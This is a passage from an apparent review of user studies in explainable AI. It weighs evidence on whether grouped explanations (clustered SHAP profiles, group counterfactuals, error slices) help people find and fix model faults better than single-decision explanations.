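*Explainable SHAP-space fall risk profiling from electronic health records* (Schulte-Althoff, Krappen and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to using grouped explanations on a ward, although it too relied on past records. Its model predicts which patients in a large German university hospital will fall. Of the 9,139 test patients who would have triggered an alert, about 16% later fell, so nurses would have to assess about six patients to find one who would fall. To make the alerts more useful, the researchers clustered the SHAP values of patients who had fallen and matched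 each new alert to one of nine profiles.

Knowing a patient's group can add useful information to a risk score. Patients in two of the profiles fell at almost the same rate, 13.8% and 13.6%, but the model relied more on signs of rehabilitation needs in the first and on cancer treatment in the second. A nurse might check how safely patients in the first group can move around, and check those in the second for weakness or nerve damage from treatment. The method sensibly leaves about 7% of alerts unassigned because they are too far from every profile.

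The evidence that SHAP-based profiles are better than clusters of the patients' raw data is weaker than it first appears. Fall rates ranged from 12.5% to 45.0% across the profiles, a much wider range than across the raw-data clusters. But the two highest rates came from profiles with only 140 and 113 patients. Without them, the range is 12.5% to 18.8%, about as narrow as for the raw-data clusters. The profiles also overlap considerably, with a silhouette score of only 0.155. Schulte-Althoff and colleagues describe nine as a useful number of groups, but not the only correct one.

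The timing of the data is also a problem here. The model used data up to the first fall for patients who fell, but data from the whole stay for everyone else. When the researchers used only data from the first 24 hours, the AUROC dropped from 0.95 to 0.80, and the share of falls the model caught at the same threshold from 67% to 10%.

A CT scan was among the main reasons for a high score in seven of the nine profiles, and a head injury was among them in one. Both often follow a fall. The researchers used timestamps to exclude anything recorded after the fall, but Ramadan and colleagues warn that dates in hospital records can misstate when information became available. Someone could check the records of a few dozen patients in those profiles to see whether the scan came before the fall or because of it.

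## What studies of users show about single and grouped explanations

The hospital team and the credit expert found faults by comparing groups of explanations, but no similar team checked whether single explanations would reveal the same faults. User studies can make this kind of comparison, although they often measure different things. Someone who looks at the bank's explanations might suspect that the model is too harsh on self-employed applicants. This hypothesis is correct if the model also does worse on self-employed applicants whose cases didn't prompt it. Someone still has to act on a correct hypothesis to improve the model.

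*Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) defines success in debugging as the share of new examples that the repaired model gets right. Most studies stop well before measuring this. Some measure only whether people can predict the model's output or whether they like the explanation.

### Comparing groups gives people ideas

Chan and colleagues interviewed five data scientists for an hour each about SUBPLEX, their tool for clustering attributions. The participants had between three months and five years of experience building models. As they explored the credit data from the previous section, they constantly compared features between groups. In one or two groups, they saw surprisingly high attributions for features that the developers had scrambled. They wondered whether the model had overfitted, data had leaked, or the explanation method was at fault. All three causes are plausible, and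 the interviews didn't establish which was right.

The participants also often selected outliers far from the centre of SUBPLEX's two-dimensional map and asked what was unusual about them. But most of them distrusted the map, and some asked where its axes were. Their scepticism was reasonable, because SUBPLEX exaggerates the gaps between clusters. Still, all five agreed that checking every feature was tedious because they couldn't keep so many in mind.

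Chan and colleagues wanted general impressions and did not try to measure effectiveness. Their study had no control group, so it cannot show how many of the same ideas the participants would have had after reading single explanations.

*Sensemaking in User-Driven Algorithm Auditing* (Mohammadzadeh, Françoise and Gouiffès, 2026) comes closer to comparing single cases with groups. In it, 60 non-experts looked for gender bias in an image-captioning model. Each person had a basic interface, a tool for masking parts of an image, or a tool for filtering and organising captions. The masking tool helped people test particular visual cues, while the filtering tool helped them see broader differences in the language the model used for men and women.

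The two tools seem to suit different questions. Masking the kitchen in one photograph might show whether it made the model write "woman", but measuring how often this happens requires a larger set of captions. The filtering tool grouped captions by their text, so the study supports comparing many outputs but doesn't show that people should group them by explanation.

Experts can also miss problems when they read explanations one at a time. In *DECODE* (2026), experts judged automatic descriptions of features that respond to text. One expert found a feature that responded to words beginning with "sta", such as "station" and "Stanford", but apparently not to "state", which had its own feature. The individual descriptions were faithful, but the expert noticed that the boundary between the features was arbitrary only after seeing them side by side.

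In *What Did My AI Learn?*, Cabrera, Ribeiro and colleagues studied how people move from noticing a model's behaviour to testing it. They asked ten data scientists to think aloud while choosing an image-captioning model with AIFinnity, a tool designed to support both steps. The participants found a range of behaviours and used the tool to validate them. Think-aloud studies are good for learning how people reason, but they can't show whether grouped explanations work better than single ones.

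### Predicting what the model will do

Ramamurthy and colleagues ran two human studies of MAME, their method for merging single explanations into a tree. In the second round of one of these, the oil-well study, the industry expert first specified which pumps should have similar explanations. MAME then produced two large groups, one mostly of pumps that were producing oil and the other mostly of pumps that weren't. The expert said the groups differed because operators are more likely to run non-producing pumps hard until they fail. The second round is weaker evidence than the first because the expert had helped to define the groups.

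The other study involved 30 data scientists from three technology companies, none of them experts in lending. It used the HELOC credit data and a random forest that predicted repayment. Each participant saw four groups, produced by MAME, submodular pick, or a two-step method that generates LIME explanations and then clusters them. For each of ten applicants, they chose the most similar group and guessed the model's predicted probability of repayment.

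People who used MAME chose the correct group for seven of the ten applicants on average. People who used the other methods chose correctly for fewer than three, about as many as they would by guessing among the four groups. MAME users also estimated the probability most accurately, with a mean squared error of about 0.036. That is a typical error of about 19 percentage points, which is good only if the model's predictions varied by much more than that. All 30 participants saw groups, so the study compares ways of grouping and can't show whether groups are better than single explanations.

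Warren, Keane and colleagues (2023) compared single and grouped explanations in *Explaining Groups of Instances Counterfactually for XAI*. The idea came from focus groups with dairy farmers, who were trying out models that predict disease in cows. The models often predicted illness for several similar cows at once, and the farmers thought one shared explanation would tell them more about illness in the herd than a different explanation for each cow.

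The test involved 207 members of the public and a model that predicted whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. In the training phase, participants guessed the model's prediction for 40 people, who were grouped into eight sets of five similar people. After each guess, participants saw the model's actual prediction and a counterfactual explanation.

Some participants saw a different counterfactual for each person. For example, the prediction for Mary might change if she worked 62 hours a week, and the prediction for Joe might change if he worked 45. Others saw the same target for everyone in a set, such as 50 hours. A third group saw the shared targets along with a hint that the person belonged to a group with similar characteristics. All participants then guessed the model's predictions for 40 new people, without explanations.

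| Explanations during training | Correct answers in the test | Improvement since training |
|---|---|---|
| Single | 81.6% | 1.9 points |
| Grouped | 83.9% | 4.9 points |
| Grouped, with a hint | 83.2% | 3.4 points |

Average scores for single and grouped explanations differed by about one correct answer out of 40, and the type of explanation had no significant effect in the main analysis. Warren and colleagues also report a significant trend (p = 0.013) of accuracy rising from single explanations, to grouped explanations, to grouped explanations with a hint. However, the average scores don't follow that order, because people who saw the hint did slightly worse than those who saw grouped explanations without it.

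Participants were right about 80% of the time during training, which left little room for explanations to help. They tended to do better on a set when its five members appeared close together, and this tendency was strongest with the hint. The evidence is weak because there were only eight sets, but showing similar cases one after another would be an easy change.

The study provides little evidence about debugging because the researchers chose only cases that the model had classified correctly, so participants had no mistakes to find. The same team published user tests of the method at a conference the following year, in *Explaining Multiple Instances Counterfactually* (Warren, Delaney and colleagues, 2024).

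### Whether people's hypotheses are correct

People who see single explanations may notice that something is odd without knowing what to conclude. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020), Adebayo and colleagues asked 54 people to rate whether a dog-breed classifier was ready to sell, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). They saw the classifier's predictions and heatmaps from three attribution methods.

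When the classifier relied on a shortcut, most people said the heatmap didn't highlight the part of the picture they expected, but they did not firmly reject the classifier. Its median rating was 2 with two of the heatmap methods and 3 with the third, Integrated Gradients. A normal classifier also got a median of 3 with Integrated Gradients, so that method did little to help people tell the two apart.

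Participants were much harsher on classifiers with mislabelled training data or scrambled weights, but mainly because they could see that the predictions were wrong. People may rely less on the predictions when they know the subject less well than they know dogs.

*Feature-Guided Neighbor Selection for Non-Expert Evaluation of Model Predictions* (2025) tested explanations made up of similar examples. Better-chosen examples reduced the time non-experts spent on each prediction from about 16 seconds to 13. People rated the explanations' helpfulness at about 4.4 on average when the prediction was correct, but only 3.2 when it was wrong. Someone looking for a model's mistakes would need explanations that help in both cases.

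Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023), in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, tested whether groups of errors lead people to correct hypotheses. Their model detected objects in photographs. Fifteen computer science students looked at sets of 20 pictures, each set showing one kind of object, such as skis or broccoli. Some sets were slices found by Domino or PlaneSpot, and others were random samples of the model's errors. For each set, the students described the kind of picture they thought the model did badly on.

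Johnson and colleagues then searched for more pictures that fitted each description. They counted a hypothesis as correct if the model's accuracy on those pictures was at least 20 percentage points lower than its accuracy on that kind of object overall. The students produced 180 hypotheses, and the researchers found enough pictures to check 136 of them.

| Source of the pictures | Correct hypotheses | Pictures that fitted the description |
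|---|---|---|
| Random errors | 35% | 8.8 of 20 |
| PlaneSpot | 49% | 12.8 of 20 |
| Domino | 73% | 12.9 of 20 |

Domino helped people considerably. Hypotheses based on its slices were correct more often than those based on random errors, which was the only statistically significant difference in correctness, but about a quarter were still wrong. PlaneSpot did no better than Domino, although it had found more of the planted blindspots in the SpotCheck benchmark. How well a method recovers planted groups may therefore be a poor guide to how much it helps people.

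A description that fitted most of a slice was no more likely to be correct than descriptions in general. When at least 15 of the 20 pictures fitted, 60% of the hypotheses were correct, compared with 61% of all hypotheses based on Domino and PlaneSpot. Johnson and colleagues think this is because the methods look for errors, so a slice can leave out the model's successes, as in the earlier zebra example. The students even found descriptions that fitted almost nine of 20 random errors.

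People also interpreted the same slice differently. Three students saw each of the 40 slices from Domino and PlaneSpot, and all three gave the same description for only a quarter of them, such as one showing broccoli on pizza. For 30% of the slices, each student described a different kind of picture. A team could turn such disagreements into several hypotheses to test, but an analyst working alone might never think of the alternatives.

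Several students wanted to see more than 20 pictures. Johnson and colleagues suggest letting people check their ideas immediately and showing them counterexamples, such as pictures that fit the description but that the model got right. This would also help people who pick out errors by hand, a practice that Errudite, a 2019 paper on an error-analysis tool, criticises as biased. If 12 of 20 hand-picked errors involve long documents, the model may seem weak on long documents. But if 60% of all the documents are long, it may do no worse on them than on short ones.

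Suggested groupings can also influence what people look for. The experts in *DECODE* could see clusters of similar descriptions from automatic explainers. One expert read the cluster "missing" before looking at the examples, searched for that pattern and found few matches. The expert marked the description as needing revision, but someone with less time or experience might have accepted it.

Johnson and colleagues tested slices based on errors and learned representations of pictures, so their results don't show how people would do with clusters of attributions. Warren and colleagues describe a more direct test of grouped explanations, in which 21 people used AReS, which summarises the changes that would reverse decisions for different subgroups. The summaries appeared to help people detect bias, but Warren and colleagues say it is unclear whether the differences were statistically significant.

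### What people prefer

Developers often say they want to see several training examples at once. In *Towards User-Focused Research in Training Data Attribution for Human-Centered Explainable AI*, Nguyen, Bertram and colleagues (2024) interviewed ten people who use or develop machine-learning systems and then surveyed 31 model developers. The surveyed developers imagined debugging a bird classifier and a credit-scoring model, and chose how many relevant training examples, from one to ten, they would like to see for one error by each model.

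The developers chose ten in 64% of cases, and nobody chose fewer than three. They said a group gave them a better overview of the error and helped them check their ideas about its cause. Some might have chosen more than ten if they could, but others wanted a group small enough to keep the work manageable. Some also wanted to know the effect of removing a training example, while others preferred to see the effect of changing its label or giving it more weight.

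This is good evidence that developers dislike relying on one training example, but Nguyen and colleagues did not measure whether ten examples helped developers find the right cause. The examples also explained a single error, so the survey doesn't show that developers want to group a model's decisions.

People seem to prefer rules to describe an existing group. In a small study for *Explaining Black-Box Clustering Pipelines With Cluster-Explorer* (2024), participants rated descriptions of 12 clusterings. The best rule-based method scored 5.92 on average, while showing the member closest to the cluster's average scored only 1.7. That member is easy to find, but readers must guess which of its features the others share.

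People's preferences are a poor measure of what they understand. In the study by Warren and colleagues, people who saw grouped explanations with the hint were somewhat more satisfied than those who saw the same explanations without it (28.5 against 25.8), but slightly less accurate on the test. Neither difference is strong evidence about the hint, but together they show that satisfaction can be higher even when accuracy is lower.

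Other studies leave this question open because they measure only people's experience of a tool. For example, *Explaining AI Without Code* (2026) gave ten novices and ten experts global and single-decision explanations, either one after another or together. It measured usability and satisfaction, so it can't show which arrangement helps people understand a model.

### From a correct hypothesis to a better model

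Researchers sometimes treat choosing the better of two models as a test of debugging. *Towards Benchmarking the Utility of Explanations for Model Debugging* (2021) describes this test and another in which people try to identify a model's wrong reasons. Ribeiro and colleagues used the first with the newsgroup classifiers and the second with the classifier that used snow as evidence of a wolf. Choosing between models helps when a better one already exists, but developers usually have to build it themselves.

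*Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (2025) links people's judgements to the repair of a model. In six sessions, computer science graduate students marked the concepts they thought a model shouldn't use. Developers can then remove those concepts and retrain the model. The students didn't compare single and grouped explanations of decisions, so the sessions don't show which kind leads to better repairs.

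In a direct test, researchers would give developers the same faulty model, randomly assign them single or grouped explanations, and allow them equal time to repair it. They would then need to compare the repaired models' accuracy on new data, both overall and for each relevant group, because a better average can hide harm to one group, as it did in one of Delzer and Bender's repairs.

Such a test should also include domain experts. Data scientists, an oil-industry expert and members of the public have all used groups to form ideas about a model, but the clearest evidence about whether such ideas are correct comes from 15 students looking at photographs of everyday objects. A doctor might do better than the students because medical knowledge would rule out some hypotheses, or worse because the doctor already had a favourite explanation.

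None of these studies tested grouped explanations on people affected by the decisions. Participants in Warren and colleagues' test guessed the model's predictions about strangers, while an applicant refused a loan would want to know whether to complain or what to change. A grouped explanation might help with a complaint by showing that the bank had refused many others for the same reason. It would be less helpful if the recommended change suited most of the group but not that applicant.

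People affected by a model's decisions are currently more likely to get explanations of single decisions than of groups of decisions. In *Policy alone is probably not the solution* (2025), developers wrote explanations for the users of a system that analyses images. For individual decisions, 98% of their solutions highlighted pixels or drew boxes on the image, often without explaining how to read these marks. Only 21% reported how well the model worked for different subpopulations, which were defined by age, gender or severity rather than by the reasons for the model's decisions.
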